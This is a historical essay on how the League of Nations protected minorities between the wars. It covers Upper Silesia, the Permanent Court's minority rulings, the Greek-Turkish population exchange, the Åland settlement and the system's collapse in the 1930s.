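Jewish organisations had hoped that Poland would seek an extension or a new form of protection, and Nahum Goldmann of the Jewish Agency raised the subject with Polish diplomats in 1936. Nothing came of it. On 15 July 1937 Calonder closed the commission with a speech that commended the minorities to the "generosity" of their two states. (The United Nations study wrongly dates the end of the system to 1935.)

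Before the end of the month, mobs were attacking Jewish shops and synagogues, and Germany had begun to apply its anti-Jewish laws. Adolf Eichmann, then an official in the SS security service, had Jewish leaders arrested, registered the Jewish population and took control of businesses. On 2 August the government stripped Bernheim of his German citizenship.

In November, Germany and Poland issued identical declarations on minorities. Germany had pressed for them to protect the Germans in Poland, and they covered only Germans and Poles.

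### Why it worked better than Geneva

Reciprocity was probably the main reason Germany complied. The proclamation of August 1934 came ten months after Germany announced its withdrawal from the League, when the Council had little power over it. But Germany still wanted Poland to observe the convention in Katowice, and it would have been hard to insist on that while openly breaking the same treaty in Gleiwitz. The declarations of November 1937 also suggest that reciprocity mattered, because once Germany could protect the German minority in Poland without protecting Jews, it did so. Concern for foreign opinion may have helped too.

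Reciprocity also encouraged reprisals, since each government could treat the minority of the other's nationality in its territory as a hostage. Calonder tried to stop this in the theatre disputes by ruling that one state's breach did not excuse the other's.

The direct right to complain was nearly as important. The two governments brought only 18 cases against each other in fifteen years, while their inhabitants brought thousands. Kaeckenbeeck concluded that international bodies cannot protect people in transferred territories if "only the Governments themselves" can start the procedure. Bernheim's case supports his conclusion. Jewish groups also sent the League petitions about Germany that spring, but the Council considered only Bernheim's.

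This right was useful because Calonder could hear both sides within a few miles of the dispute, but it gave him no power over a government that had decided to refuse. Marek Korowicz, who had run the Polish Minorities Office, acknowledged that Calonder often calmed relations but thought the system had failed to protect minorities. He argued in 1946 that Germans and Poles could no longer live together and that only moving the minorities would have worked. Kaeckenbeeck called the system a partial success, though he admitted that both minorities had declined under it. *Legal situation of the Jewish minority*, which compares Upper Silesia with the Saar and Danzig in the 1930s, finds that petitions did little to stop Jews losing their civil rights.

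The fixed term is the most doubtful of the explanations. It made the duties easier for both states to accept in 1922, and in 1934 it may have made Nazi officials more willing to tolerate concessions to a small Jewish population, since they knew when the concessions would end. But it also ended the protection on a set date, whether or not people still needed it. For the Jews, the four years after Bernheim's petition were valuable chiefly as time to emigrate.

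## What the Permanent Court decided on minority rights, 1923 to 1935

The inhabitants of Upper Silesia could take complaints to the Mixed Commission, but no minority could bring a case before the Permanent Court of International Justice, because only states could be parties to its cases. Minority disputes reached the Court in two ways. Article 12 of the Polish treaty, and similar clauses in most of the other treaties, allowed a member of the League Council to sue the state bound by the treaty. The Council could also ask the Court for an advisory opinion. These opinions were not binding, but the Council followed all those it requested. Latvia and Estonia had agreed only to advisory opinions, as had Finland for the Åland Islands.

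The United Nations study counts eight minority matters before the Court. Three were contested cases that Germany brought against Poland, only one of which reached judgment, and five were requests for advisory opinions. Six matters concerned Germans in Poland, one concerned Poles in Danzig, and one concerned Greeks in Albania. Each of these minorities had a kin state to press its claims. None of the matters concerned Jews or Ukrainians. The count omits rulings under separate agreements, such as the 1925 opinion on the exchange of Greek and Turkish populations.

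### The German settlers, 1923

From 1886 the Prussian state bought land in its Polish provinces and handed it to German settlers to strengthen the German population there. Under the usual contract, a settler held his farm in perpetuity for a fixed rent. He also needed a formal transfer of title, the *Auflassung*, which some settlers had not received by the armistice of 11 November 1918. Poland then took over Prussia's state property under the Treaty of Versailles. A Polish law of July 1920 replaced Prussia with the Polish treasury in the land registers and let the treasury demand the eviction of people who held land under contracts with the Prussian state.

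In November 1921 a German association in Poland telegraphed the League of Nations that several thousand farming families had been ordered to leave by 1 December. Poland promised several times to wait while the League's Council studied the matter, but it disputed the conclusion of a committee of jurists that the settlers should stay. The Council therefore asked the Permanent Court of International Justice whether the dispute fell within the League's powers and whether Poland was meeting its international obligations (*Colons allemands en Pologne*, 1923).

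Poland argued that only individual Council members could raise a breach, and that a committee had raised this one. The Court answered on 10 September 1923 that three members had reported the matter, and that it made no difference whether they also formed a committee. This answer protected the Committees of Three, which the treaties did not mention.

The Court found against Poland on the main question. According to Motta's *The Permanent Court of Justice and the German Minority in Poland (1923–1934)* (2021), it held that the settlers had acquired a right to their land before any entry in the register, and that the Polish treasury had simply replaced Prussia as the other party to their contracts. The Court understood why Poland wanted to undo the Prussian settlement programme, but held that that aim did not justify taking away private rights.

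The 1920 law did not mention Germans, but Prussia had chosen the settlers because they were German, so a rule against people with Prussian contracts was in practice a rule against Germans. A few Polish citizens who were not German had bought such farms from the first holders, but the Court thought this made no substantial difference. The Court said: "There must be equality in fact as well as ostensible legal equality." Article 8 of the Polish treaty promised both, and the Court had now established that a neutrally worded statute could breach it by discriminating in its effects.

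The Council proposed compensation for settlers whose possession Poland had disturbed, rather than simply the return of their farms. In 1924 it approved an agreement that Germany and Poland had negotiated. Poland paid 2.7 million zloty to 500 settlers, apparently as a result of this dispute.

### Polish nationality, 1923

The Court gave its second opinion on the treaty, *Acquisition of Polish Nationality*, on 15 September 1923. Article 4 gave Polish nationality to people born in the territory to parents habitually resident there. Poland argued that the parents must have been resident both on the day of the birth and on 10 January 1920, when the treaty came into force. On that reading, a man born in Poznań whose parents had moved to Berlin in 1910 would be a foreigner. This mattered because Poland could liquidate the property of German nationals but had promised its own citizens equal treatment.

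The Council had requested the opinion over Poland's formal opposition. The Court held that the parents' residence at the time of the birth was enough, since their later movements could not affect the child's nationality.

The two governments then negotiated the details in Vienna under Georges Kaeckenbeeck, the president of the Upper Silesian tribunal. Their convention of 30 August 1924 gave automatic citizenship to people who had lived in the territory from the start of 1908 until January 1920. It also provided for the departure of 28,000 to 30,000 people who had opted for German nationality and 5,000 who had opted for Polish. Individual disputes continued, and in August 1929, nearly six years after the opinion, Poland conceded citizenship in 112 cases and suspended the liquidation of those people's property.

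### Schools in Upper Silesia, 1928 and 1931

In 1926 the authorities in Polish Upper Silesia investigated applications to German minority schools and invalidated 7,114 of them. Some parents had failed to appear for questioning, and in other cases officials decided that the child did not belong to the German minority. Their suspicion had some basis, as Motta reports that many Polish parents chose German schools because Germans controlled the local economy and a German education led to better jobs. But many people in the region spoke both languages and had no strong attachment to either nation, so officials had no reliable way to tell who was German.

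The Council arranged for educational experts to examine the children's language skills. This worked well enough for a year, and then Germany sued. In its judgment of 26 April 1928, *Rights of Minorities in Upper Silesia (Minority Schools)*, the Court ruled that the authorities could not verify or dispute a person's declaration that he belonged to a minority. Four judges dissented. The rule let some Polish families into German schools, but letting officials decide who belonged to a minority would probably have been worse. They could have shrunk the minority by reclassifying its members, much as Romania had denied its Jews equality by classing them as foreigners.

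The judgment covered only two school years, and the governments went on arguing about the children whom the language tests had excluded. The Council asked the Court about them in January 1931. In its opinion of 15 May, *Access to German Minority Schools in Upper Silesia* (1931), the Court answered that the authorities could not now refuse these children because of the tests. A child who had been six in 1926 was by then about eleven. The wider schools dispute lasted until the compromise of November 1934.

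### Poles in Danzig, 1932

Danzig was a mainly German city that the peacemakers had separated from Germany and placed under League protection. Poland had treaty rights there and was this time the kin state. It wanted to use the League's procedure for disputes with Danzig to complain that the city was breaking its own constitution in its treatment of Poles. The opinion of 4 February 1932, *Treatment of Polish Nationals and Other Persons of Polish Origin or Speech*, rejected that claim because Poland's rights came from treaties and not from the city's constitution. But the Court also held, applying the principle it had used against Poland in 1923, that the treaty ban on discrimination covered a general measure whose real target was Poles. In 1933 Poland and Danzig negotiated their own agreement on the subject.

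### Greek schools in Albania, 1935

Albania's Orthodox Christians attended Greek schools under Ottoman rule, until 1912. In its declaration of October 1921, Albania promised minorities the same treatment "in law and in fact" as other nationals. Article 5 gave them "an equal right to maintain, manage and control at their own expense" schools and other institutions, and to use their own language there.

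A League Secretariat memorandum of May 1924 reported that Albania was drafting a law against private schools, and that its representative thought the law compatible with the declaration because it would apply to everyone. The Council took no action. Albania's 1928 constitution allowed private schools, but a 1933 amendment declared: "Private schools of all categories at present in operation will be closed." A Council committee took up the petitions that followed, and in January 1935 the Council asked the Court whether Albania's defence was sound.

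Albania argued that an equal right meant the same right other people had, so once the majority had lost its private schools, the minority could not claim to keep its own without becoming privileged. Greece replied that the declaration was meant to guarantee freedom of education, and that applying one rule to groups with different needs would produce only the appearance of equality.

On 6 April 1935, the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Albania by eight votes to three in *Minority Schools in Albania*. The Court held that the minority treaties were meant both to put minorities on an equal footing with other nationals and to give them suitable means of preserving their traditions and character. It thought the two purposes inseparable, because a minority that had to give up its own institutions would not be truly equal.

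The Court then reasoned that because Article 4 of the declaration already promised all Albanians equality before the law, the phrase "in law and in fact" in Article 5 had to mean something more. Equality in law rules out discrimination of any kind, but equality in fact may require treating groups in different situations differently, so that they end up in a balanced position. The amendment treated everyone equally in form, but its effect was unequal because the Albanian majority would still find schools that met its needs in the state system, while the Greeks would lose the only schools designed for theirs.

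British Jewish leaders had warned in 1919 that a dominant nation could turn equal rights against a minority in this way. The settlers' case had been easier because nearly all the people whose farms the Polish law threatened were German. In Albania the majority lost its private schools too, so the Court had to go further and find that a loss that fell on everyone could still be unequal because it hurt one group more.

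The Court read "equal right" as a minimum. A minority always had the rights specified in the declaration, and if the state gave the majority wider ones, the minority had to receive those as well. On Albania's reading, a government could abolish the minority's right by abolishing everybody's. The Court also relied on Article 6, which required public primary schools to teach in a minority's language in districts where many of its members lived. State schools were therefore meant to exist alongside private ones, so the Court treated Albania's evidence that its state schools had improved as irrelevant.

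### The dissent

The three dissenters included the Court's president, Sir Cecil Hurst. He had sat on the committee of jurists that supported the German settlers in 1922, so he is unlikely to have been indifferent to minorities. The other two, Count Rostworowski and Demetre Negulesco, came from Poland and Romania, which were both bound by minority treaties.

Hurst, Rostworowski and Negulesco argued in *Opinion individuelle* that "equal" has no meaning without a comparison, so a right to schools that the Greeks held whatever happened to other Albanians could not accurately be called equal. The article began with a general promise of the same treatment and then introduced the right to schools with the words "in particular", which made that right an application of the promise. In their view, "in law and in fact" meant that officials had to apply equality in practice, but it did not license "an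 elusive search after a perfect equilibrium".

The dissenting judges also looked at the drafting history. In 1921 Greece had proposed a right to schools without the word "equal", and had presented this as going beyond the ordinary minority treaties. The declaration that Albania signed restored the word. Clemenceau, in his letter to Paderewski, had described the corresponding Polish article simply as a protection against discrimination. The majority answered that Albania had not contested the Greek proposal, and that the Council's rapporteur had said the declaration met most of Greece's suggestions.

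Lastly, the dissenters questioned how a court could weigh the minority's interest in private schools against the state's interest in controlling education. Without clear words in the treaty, they saw no objective standard for deciding which interest should prevail.

The dissenters are more convincing on the word "equal" and probably on the drafting too. But their reading gives the minority little protection. It would stop Albania from closing only the Greek schools, which the general ban on discrimination already did, but would let it close them along with all other private schools. That would do little harm to a majority that could rely on state schools. The Court's reading fits the purpose of the treaties better, although it required judges to decide which institutions a minority cannot do without. The opinion left the Council to persuade Albania to reopen the schools.

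### The cases Germany dropped

The remaining contested cases never reached a ruling on the merits. One concerned the Prince of Pless, a Silesian magnate who owned estates and coal mines and gave money to German nationalist organisations. Germany objected to how Polish officials had taxed him for 1925 to 1930. Whether large employers in the region should hire Germans or Poles was also in dispute. In the other case, Germany accused Poland of applying its land reform to small and medium German estates while sparing large Polish ones. The reform's wording was neutral, like that of the law of 1920, so a judgment would have tested how far equality in fact applied when a state redistributed land.

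Germany asked for interim protection in both cases in 1933, and the Court did not order it. In October, Germany announced that it was leaving the League. It then withdrew both suits, and the Court closed them on 2 December 1933. Motta writes that Germany and Poland had reached an agreement about Pless, but it didn't last. In August 1934 the Polish authorities sequestrated his businesses, and by then Germany was no longer using the Court to protect him.

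### Whether the rulings changed conduct

Motta finds that bilateral talks followed all the Court's decisions in the German-Polish disputes. This was also true of disputes outside the minority clauses. In 1926 the Court held that Poland had unlawfully taken over a nitrate factory at Chorzów in Upper Silesia, but the two governments settled the compensation only by direct agreement in November 1928. The rulings seem to have improved Germany's bargaining position more than they changed how Polish officials behaved. They also came slowly, and a farmer who had already lost his land might get only money.

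A binding judgment had no separate means of enforcement. If a state disobeyed, the Covenant required the Council to propose what steps to take, so the case went back to the governments that had preferred not to handle it.

In 1922 the League Assembly urged Council members to take legal disputes to the Court without unnecessary delay, but most governments ignored this advice. The United Nations study explains that many people considered minority questions political, and preferred discreet advice to a public judgment for the same reasons that they preferred the committees' private talks to a Council debate. They feared that irredentists would exploit a condemnation. This fear was reasonable because the only government that sued, Germany, wanted to change its border with Poland. A case brought by Britain or Sweden would have been harder to dismiss as border politics, but neither had enough at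 stake to accept a quarrel with Poland.

Giving the Court more jurisdiction would not by itself have changed much for minorities, although Hans Kelsen, one of the leading jurists of the period, thought the greatest mistake of the Versailles system was to give the Council, rather than the Court, the main role in settling disputes. The Court already had compulsory jurisdiction over Poland under the treaty of 1919, but the Ukrainians of Galicia could not use it because no government on the Council was willing to sue on their behalf.

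## Moving minorities or giving them self-rule: Greece, Turkey and Åland in the 1920s

The Polish official Marek Korowicz thought only moving the minorities would have worked in Upper Silesia. Greece and Turkey tried this in 1923, when they agreed to exchange most of Greece's Muslims for most of Turkey's Orthodox Christians. In 1921, by contrast, the League Council kept the Åland Islands, a Swedish-speaking part of Finland, under Finnish sovereignty. The islanders stayed where they were and had their own parliament.

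### The convention of January 1923

Greece landed troops at Smyrna, now İzmir, in 1919 and fought its way into Anatolia. The Turkish army broke the Greek front in August 1922, and about a million Orthodox Christians fled to Greece. Fridtjof Nansen, the League's high commissioner for refugees, proposed a population exchange. The two governments signed a convention at Lausanne on 30 January 1923, when most of the Christians it covered had already left.

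The *Convention Concerning the Exchange of Greek and Turkish Populations* (1923), as published by the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, required a "compulsory exchange" of Turkish nationals of the Greek Orthodox religion and Greek nationals of the Muslim religion from 1 May 1923. Nobody could return without the permission of the government concerned. The convention also covered everyone who had left since 18 October 1912, when Greece joined the First Balkan War, so the refugees of 1922 lost any right to go home. Turkey was still holding many able-bodied Greek men whose families had fled, and these men were to leave first.

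Religion alone decided who had to move between Greece and Turkey. Orthodox villagers from central Anatolia who spoke only Turkish had to go to Greece, and Greek-speaking Muslims from Crete had to go to Turkey. The Lausanne convention gave nobody a choice, whereas the Permanent Court later let people in Upper Silesia declare for themselves which minority they belonged to. The Greek census of 1928 counted about 1.2 million refugees, some 1.1 million of them from Turkey. Under the convention, about 355,000 Muslims left Greece for Turkey, and some 190,000 Christians still in Turkey left for Greece.

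Article 2 exempted the Greeks who had been "established" in Constantinople, now Istanbul, before 30 October 1918, and the Muslims of Western Thrace, the strip of Greece next to the Turkish border. Each group numbered roughly 100,000. Turkey had wanted the Greeks out of Istanbul too, and the Muslims of Thrace stayed as a counterweight to them.

### The Mixed Commission and the opinion of 1925

A Mixed Commission of four Greek members, four Turkish members and three neutrals supervised the exchange. The League Council chose the neutrals from countries that had stayed out of the First World War. The commission decided by majority, so the neutrals could settle a matter when the Greek and Turkish members disagreed. In Upper Silesia, by contrast, Felix Calonder could only advise the governments.

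The commission also had to value the hundreds of thousands of farms, houses and shops that emigrants had left behind and could no longer visit. Each emigrant was to receive a declaration of the sum due to him and, in principle, property of equal value and the same kind in his new country. The government that owed more overall would then pay the other the difference in cash. The commission never finished the valuations. In June 1930 the two governments largely cancelled their claims against each other and kept the property, leaving the emigrants with only what their new state had given them.

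The first dispute was over the word "established". Turkey wanted to use its own law on domicile to decide which Greeks could stay in Istanbul, and in the autumn of 1924 the city's authorities began expelling people they considered exchangeable. Greece appealed to the League Council. The Mixed Commission, including its Greek and Turkish members, agreed unanimously to ask for the Permanent Court's opinion.

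The Court answered on 21 February 1925 that "established" meant lasting residence, a question of fact that did not depend on either country's law. Applying national laws could have produced one test in Istanbul and another in Thrace. To be exempt, a Greek had to live within the city's boundaries as defined by a law of 1912, and to have arrived, from anywhere, before 30 October 1918, intending to stay for an extended period. A shop, a professional practice or a long employment contract would be good evidence of that intention. Turkey objected that this infringed its sovereignty, and the Court replied that making binding agreements is itself a use of sovereignty. The Mixed Commission, not the Turkish courts, was to decide individual cases.

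The opinion gave the commission a workable rule but did not address the most sensitive case. Three weeks earlier, Turkey had expelled the Ecumenical Patriarch, the senior bishop of the Orthodox world, saying he had come to the city too late. Greece's representative raised the expulsion in his speech to the Court, but the judges did not consider it because the Council had not included it in its request. The patriarch abdicated in May, and his successor was a man whom Turkey accepted as established. *Turkey-Greece Population Exchange Cases in the Permanent Court of International Justice* describes the Court's second opinion on the exchange, about an agreement of December 1926, as relatively more favourable to Turkey. The governments stopped arguing about individual residents only in 1930, when they recognised nearly everyone still living in the two exempt areas as established.

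### What the exchange cost and whether it brought peace

The refugees increased Greece's population of about five million by more than a fifth within a few years. Families slept in schools, theatres and tents, and typhus and malaria killed many of them. The League set up a Refugee Settlement Commission and backed a 1924 loan that raised about £10 million for land, houses and tools. Turkey had fewer people to settle, but it lost a large share of its merchants and skilled craftsmen, and many of the houses meant for incoming Muslims were in ruins. Lord Curzon, the British foreign secretary, called the exchange "a thoroughly bad and vicious solution" but supported it at Lausanne.

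Defenders of the population exchange could point to the friendship treaty that Greece and Turkey signed in October 1930, eight years after their war. According to League of Nations figures, Greeks made up about 43 percent of the population of Greek Macedonia in 1912 and 89 percent in 1926. Neither country now had a large minority to distrust or a large population of ethnic kin across the border to rescue.

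This argument has some force, but the exchange also delayed the peace it was supposed to bring. Arhire (2025), in *Relațiile dintre Grecia și Turcia (1923-1930)*, describes repeated disputes over how to apply the convention in the years after Lausanne. Greece's defeat had in any case ended its hopes of ruling western Anatolia, and the reconciliation of 1930 became possible partly because the Greek government gave up its refugees' property claims. The exchange probably made friendship easier to keep, but it is much harder to show that friendship required it. Its apparent success also gave later governments a precedent for the far larger expulsions of 1945 to 1949.

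### The Greeks of Istanbul and the Muslims of Western Thrace

The exempted groups still needed someone to protect them. In *The Treaty of Lausanne* (1923), Turkey promised its non-Muslims equality, and Article 37 made those promises fundamental laws. Article 45 required Greece to grant the same rights to its Muslims. The League guaranteed both sets of duties, but the Mixed Commission closed in 1934 and the League in 1946. After that, each minority had only its kin state to speak for it.

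In November 1942 Turkey imposed a wealth tax, and officials commonly charged non-Muslims several times what they charged Muslims with similar means. People who could not pay lost their businesses, and the government sent some of the men to labour camps. Greece was then under Axis occupation and could do nothing. But the tax fell just as heavily on Jews and Armenians, so it was not aimed at Greece in particular.

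On 6 September 1955, while Greece and Turkey were at odds over Cyprus, mobs in Istanbul wrecked thousands of Greek shops and homes and dozens of churches. After a coup in 1960, a Turkish court found that members of the deposed government had helped to instigate the riots. In 1964, during another Cyprus crisis, Turkey ended a 1930 agreement on residence and expelled about 12,000 Greek citizens from Istanbul. Many had spouses and children who were Turkish citizens, and tens of thousands of people left with them or soon afterwards. Only a few thousand Greeks remain in the city.

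Greece did not expel its Muslims in return, and the community in Western Thrace still numbers about 100,000. But for decades officials made it hard for Muslims to buy land, repair their houses or get driving licences for tractors. From 1955, Article 19 of the nationality code let the government take citizenship from people of non-Greek descent who went abroad and, in its opinion, did not mean to return. About 60,000 people, most of them Muslims from Thrace, lost their citizenship this way before Greece repealed the article in 1998. The government promised equal treatment in 1991, and daily life has improved a good deal since. Greece still recognises the minority as Muslim but not as Turkish, and appoints its muftis over the objections of many of its members. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Greece in 2008 for dissolving the Turkish Union of Xanthi, but Greek courts have refused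 to restore the association.

Reciprocity was supposed to make each government careful, because the other could retaliate. It did little to stop Turkey from acting against the Greeks of Istanbul in 1955 or 1964, even though Greece could have retaliated against its own Muslim minority of about 100,000. Both governments were bargaining over Cyprus, and the Greeks of Istanbul became hostages because they had no say in what Athens did there and so could not escape punishment by behaving well. The Muslims of Thrace were in a similar position when Greek officials cited Istanbul to justify restrictions on them.

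Fear of Turkish retaliation may have helped to prevent a mass expulsion from Thrace. But Greece went on tolerating the Muslim community there after most of the Istanbul Greeks had gone, when there were few people left to retaliate against. More likely reasons are the Turkish army across the border, Greece's place in European institutions, and the fact that many of the Muslims were farmers who did not want to leave. Reciprocity had worked better in Upper Silesia, where Calonder was present to discourage reprisals, than in Istanbul and Thrace, where nobody did so from 1934.

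### The Åland settlement of 1921

Åland lies at the mouth of the Gulf of Bothnia, between Sweden and mainland Finland. Sweden ceded it to Russia together with Finland in 1809. When Finland became independent in 1917, the islanders asked to rejoin Sweden, and they later told the League of Nations rapporteurs that another plebiscite would show that their wish was unanimous. Finland offered them self-government instead, in a law of May 1920. Neither state wanted a war, and both agreed to accept the League Council's decision.

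On 24 June 1921 the Council gave the islands to Finland on condition that it added to the islanders' protection. In the minutes published by the League of Nations (1921), the Swedish delegate, Hjalmar Branting, spoke of "profound disappointment" and said that the Council had taken little account of the wishes of a homogeneous population, but he recognised the decision as binding.

Three days later Finland and Sweden agreed on the details. State schools on the islands would teach in Swedish, and no municipality had to support schools that taught in another language. If an outsider bought land, an islander, a municipality or the province could buy it from them, and a court would set the price if the parties could not agree. Finns who moved to Åland could vote in its elections only after five years. The Finnish president had to appoint a governor acceptable to the speaker of the islands' parliament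 or else choose from five candidates that the parliament put forward.

The Council would "watch over" these promises. The islands' parliament could complain to it, and Finland had to forward the complaint with its own comments. If the question was legal, the Council had to consult the Permanent Court. Åland's elected parliament thus had a recognised right to complain, while other minorities could only send petitions as information. Finland's envoy, Carl Enckell, had opposed such a right, arguing that the autonomy law was guarantee enough because nobody could change it without the islanders' consent.

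A separate treaty dealt with the islands' military position, which worried Sweden because Stockholm is close by. Ten states signed the *Convention respecting the Non-Fortification and Neutralisation of the Aaland Islands* (UK Treaty Series, 1922), including Finland, Sweden, Germany, Britain and France, but not Soviet Russia. It banned fortifications and bases on the islands and made them neutral in wartime. Finland could still send in troops to keep order in exceptional circumstances, and could repel a sudden attack until the other signatories were ready to help.

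The convention's drafters avoided two faults of earlier guarantees. Any signatory could refer a breach to the Council on its own, and the accused state's vote did not count towards unanimity. If the Council still was not unanimous, each signatory could carry out any measures that two-thirds of the Council recommended. The 1867 guarantee of Luxembourg had no such provisions, and Poland could always vote on complaints against itself.

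### Why the islanders never complained

The islands' parliament never used its right to appeal to the League. It had grounds to, since the Finnish president rejected 30 of the 62 bills it sent him in 1924. *International guarantees for territorial autonomies* (Spiliopoulou Åkermark, 2025) quotes a local newspaper editorial from January of that year that treated an appeal as a last resort. The parliament was also busy building a system of government from nothing, and some commentators warned that Finland had a strong position at the League.

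An unused guarantee may have been useless, or it may have helped simply by existing. Alarik Häggblom, head of the Åland government in 1974, took the second view. He wrote that the guarantee had eased relations with the mainland and let the islanders believe their national future was safe, especially when Finnish ultranationalists were gaining ground in the 1930s. Häggblom was asking Finland to revive the guarantee, so he had reason to praise it. But he also admitted that after more than fifty years the promises about land were still not fully in Finnish law, so the guarantee's existence had not secured everything.

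### Åland without the League

In 1945 the islanders asked for a new international guarantee. A 1946 bill included a promise to seek one, but the Soviet Union objected that this would limit Finland's sovereignty, and the next draft left it out. A 1950 United Nations study concluded that Finland's obligation to Sweden still existed, while its obligation to the League was suspended until the United Nations decided otherwise. The United Nations has never done so. Spiliopoulou Åkermark calls the guarantees "frozen" because the islanders kept their rights but lost the body they could complain to. The islands' parliament accepted a new autonomy act in 1951 by 17 votes to 10.

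Enckell's argument proved better than it must have sounded in 1921. Finland's parliament could not change the act without the consent of the islands' parliament, and this domestic veto did not depend on the League of Nations. Finland was a democracy with Swedish as a second national language, and Sweden, the kin state, had accepted the loss of the islands. Demilitarisation gave the neighbours their own reason to leave the settlement alone. The settlement survived the Second World War, and Finland kept the islands demilitarised when it joined NATO in 2023.

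The islanders now complain mostly about language and power. State agencies supply software and medical guidelines only in Finnish, and in one dispute the authorities did not act even after an ombudsman agreed with Åland. Finland's Supreme Court gives its opinion on whether Åland's laws exceed the islands' powers, and may later judge cases under the same laws. The Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional lawyers, criticised this double role in 2008. A committee began work on a new autonomy act in 2013, and the reform was still unfinished in 2025. The islanders want the new act to include stronger international backing. Spiliopoulou Åkermark suggests that they might seek an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, though a United Nations body would have to request it.

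### What each settlement asked of the guarantor

The exchange required a great deal of work from the League over a few years, as it had to find neutral commissioners, help interpret the convention and organise loans. Once people had moved, their old government could no longer mistreat them, so there was no promise left to enforce. This is why moving minorities is attractive, but it removes the commitment problem by carrying out the expulsion that a guarantee is supposed to prevent. For the two groups who stayed, the League's task as guarantor had no end date, and it lapsed when the League was dissolved.

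On Åland, the League had to make one decision that the losing side would accept, and then remain available. Because the islanders had self-rule, they ran their own schools and did not have to petition the League about them. The Treaty of Lausanne also promised local self-government to the Greeks of Imbros and Tenedos, two islands near the Dardanelles, but the League did not guarantee this promise. Turkey never carried it out, and nearly all the Greeks eventually left.

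Memel, Lithuania's mainly German-speaking port, had a parliament, and any League Council member could report a breach. Lithuania imposed martial law there in 1926 against the wishes of the local authorities, who had no right to complain to the Council. Lithuania later set up a special court to interpret Memel's statute, which made Lithuania a judge in its own disputes. Germany, the kin state, wanted Memel back, whereas Sweden had given up its claim to Åland.

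## The collapse of the League system, 1933 to 1939

Germany regained Memel in March 1939 by threatening to attack Lithuania. Britain and France had signed the 1924 convention on the port but did nothing to stop the transfer. By then the League's protection of minorities had been failing for more than five years.

In the autumn of 1933 the French delegation proposed a two-part resolution to the League Assembly, according to Szalayné Sándor's *International Law in the Service of the Protection of Minorities*. One part repeated the Assembly's 1922 hope that states without minority treaties would treat their minorities at least as well as the treaties required. The other dealt with the Jews of Germany, whom the Bernheim petition had helped only in Upper Silesia. The German delegation called this an internal matter and blocked that part, since resolutions had to be unanimous. On 14 October Germany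 announced that it was leaving the League. It cited a dispute over disarmament, but its departure also left the German minorities in Poland and Czechoslovakia without a government on the Council to speak for them.

### The campaign to bind every state

The states bound by the treaties had long wanted the League to bind every state or none. Latvia asked the Assembly in 1922 to study general rules on minorities, and Lithuania proposed a convention for all members in 1925. Poland asked for a committee of enquiry in 1933 and an international conference in 1934. The United Nations study of 1947 records that all these proposals failed, as did a Haitian proposal for universal rights.

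The states bound by the treaties argued that they were not inferior to other countries in culture or development, and that a good system ought to apply to all minorities. Their opponents replied that the treaties had arisen from the special circumstances of 1919, and that extending them to countries that had no minorities, or had already settled relations with them, would "create an artificial problem". This argument was a poor defence of Italy, which gained the German-speaking South Tyrol after the war and then closed its German schools.

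Poland's draft resolution of 1934 called the existing arrangement "not in harmony with the fundamental principles of international morality". The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Minor Powers Amaze League by Their Stand* reports that Turkey, Albania and Iraq, which all had minority duties, supported the plan. Canada opposed it, Sweden wanted a comprehensive study, and Switzerland accepted the principle but doubted that the time had come for a conference. The bound states' motives were not purely idealistic, since by the United Nations' account they would have accepted abolishing the system if it could not be extended. Poland could also expect the great powers to refuse, which would give it a reason to stop cooperating.

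### Poland's declaration of September 1934

Before the vote, on 13 September 1934, Józef Beck, the Polish foreign minister, told the Assembly that until a general system came into force, Poland would refuse "all co-operation with the international organizations" that supervised its treatment of minorities. According to the New Zealand delegate's report, published by the National Library of New Zealand, he said Poland's own fundamental laws would protect them. Beck did not renounce the treaty of 1919, but without Poland's replies and consent, the League's committees had no basis for negotiation.

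Beck complained that states without minority obligations used the procedure to put political pressure on states that had them. He evidently had Germany in mind, but Germany had announced its withdrawal from the League and had signed a declaration of non-aggression with Poland in January 1934. The more immediate danger was the Soviet Union, which was about to join the League with a permanent seat on the Council, where it could have taken up the complaints of Poland's Ukrainians and Belarusians.

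Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered the next day that no state could free itself from such obligations by its own decision. He added that the Treaty of Versailles, which had re-created Poland, required the country to protect minorities. Louis Barthou of France, speaking as a friend and ally of Poland, supported Simon, and Baron Aloisi of Italy said that any revision had to be lawful. Beck maintained his position, according to *League Assembly*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

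Any of these three governments could have taken Poland to the Permanent Court, but none did. France in particular needed Poland as an ally against Germany and had little reason to humiliate it over Ukrainian schools.

Romania took a similar but more limited step. After joining the Council in 1935, it announced that it would no longer comment on petitions or take part in the committees that examined them. Szalayné Sándor writes that it resumed cooperation in 1937 because of the attitude of the Little Entente, its alliance with Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia. After 1937 the Council had no rapporteur on minorities, and petitions almost stopped, although a few committees were still working in 1939.

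### German control of the Sudeten German Party

Czechoslovakia had more than three million Germans, most of them in the border districts known as the Sudetenland. Many came to accept the state during the 1920s, and German parties sat in the government from 1926 until the spring of 1938. The Depression hit the Sudetenland's export industries especially hard. Konrad Henlein, a gymnastics teacher, founded a nationalist movement in 1933, and in the 1935 election it won more than 63 percent of the German vote, according to *Die Wahlkampagne der Sudetendeutschen Partei 1935*.

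The German foreign ministry had paid Henlein's Sudeten German Party 15,000 marks a month since that year, 12,000 through the legation in Prague and 3,000 to the party's Berlin office. These figures are from ministry official Ernst Woermann's *Memorandum on increasing the Foreign Office funding of the Sudeten German Party* (1938). In August 1938 the ministry raised the Berlin payment to 5,500 marks because the office was printing more pamphlets and maps and sending party deputies to London and Paris.

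Germany also controlled what the party asked for. On 16 March 1938, days after Germany annexed Austria, its legation in Prague reported that Henlein had promised to obey its directives. According to the cable, which Harvard Law School has published, German foreign policy was to be "exclusively decisive" for the party's tactics, and the party was to stop stressing territorial autonomy and laws to protect nationalities.

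Hitler gave Henlein instructions in person on 28 March, and the foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, met the party's leaders the following day. Prosecutors at Nuremberg read the minutes aloud in 1945, and the history website PHDN reproduces the transcript. According to the minutes, the party's talks with Prague were meant to keep it out of the government through the "extension and gradual specification" of its demands. The German government was to stay in the background and let the Sudeten Germans appear to be negotiating for themselves.

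### The Runciman mission and Munich

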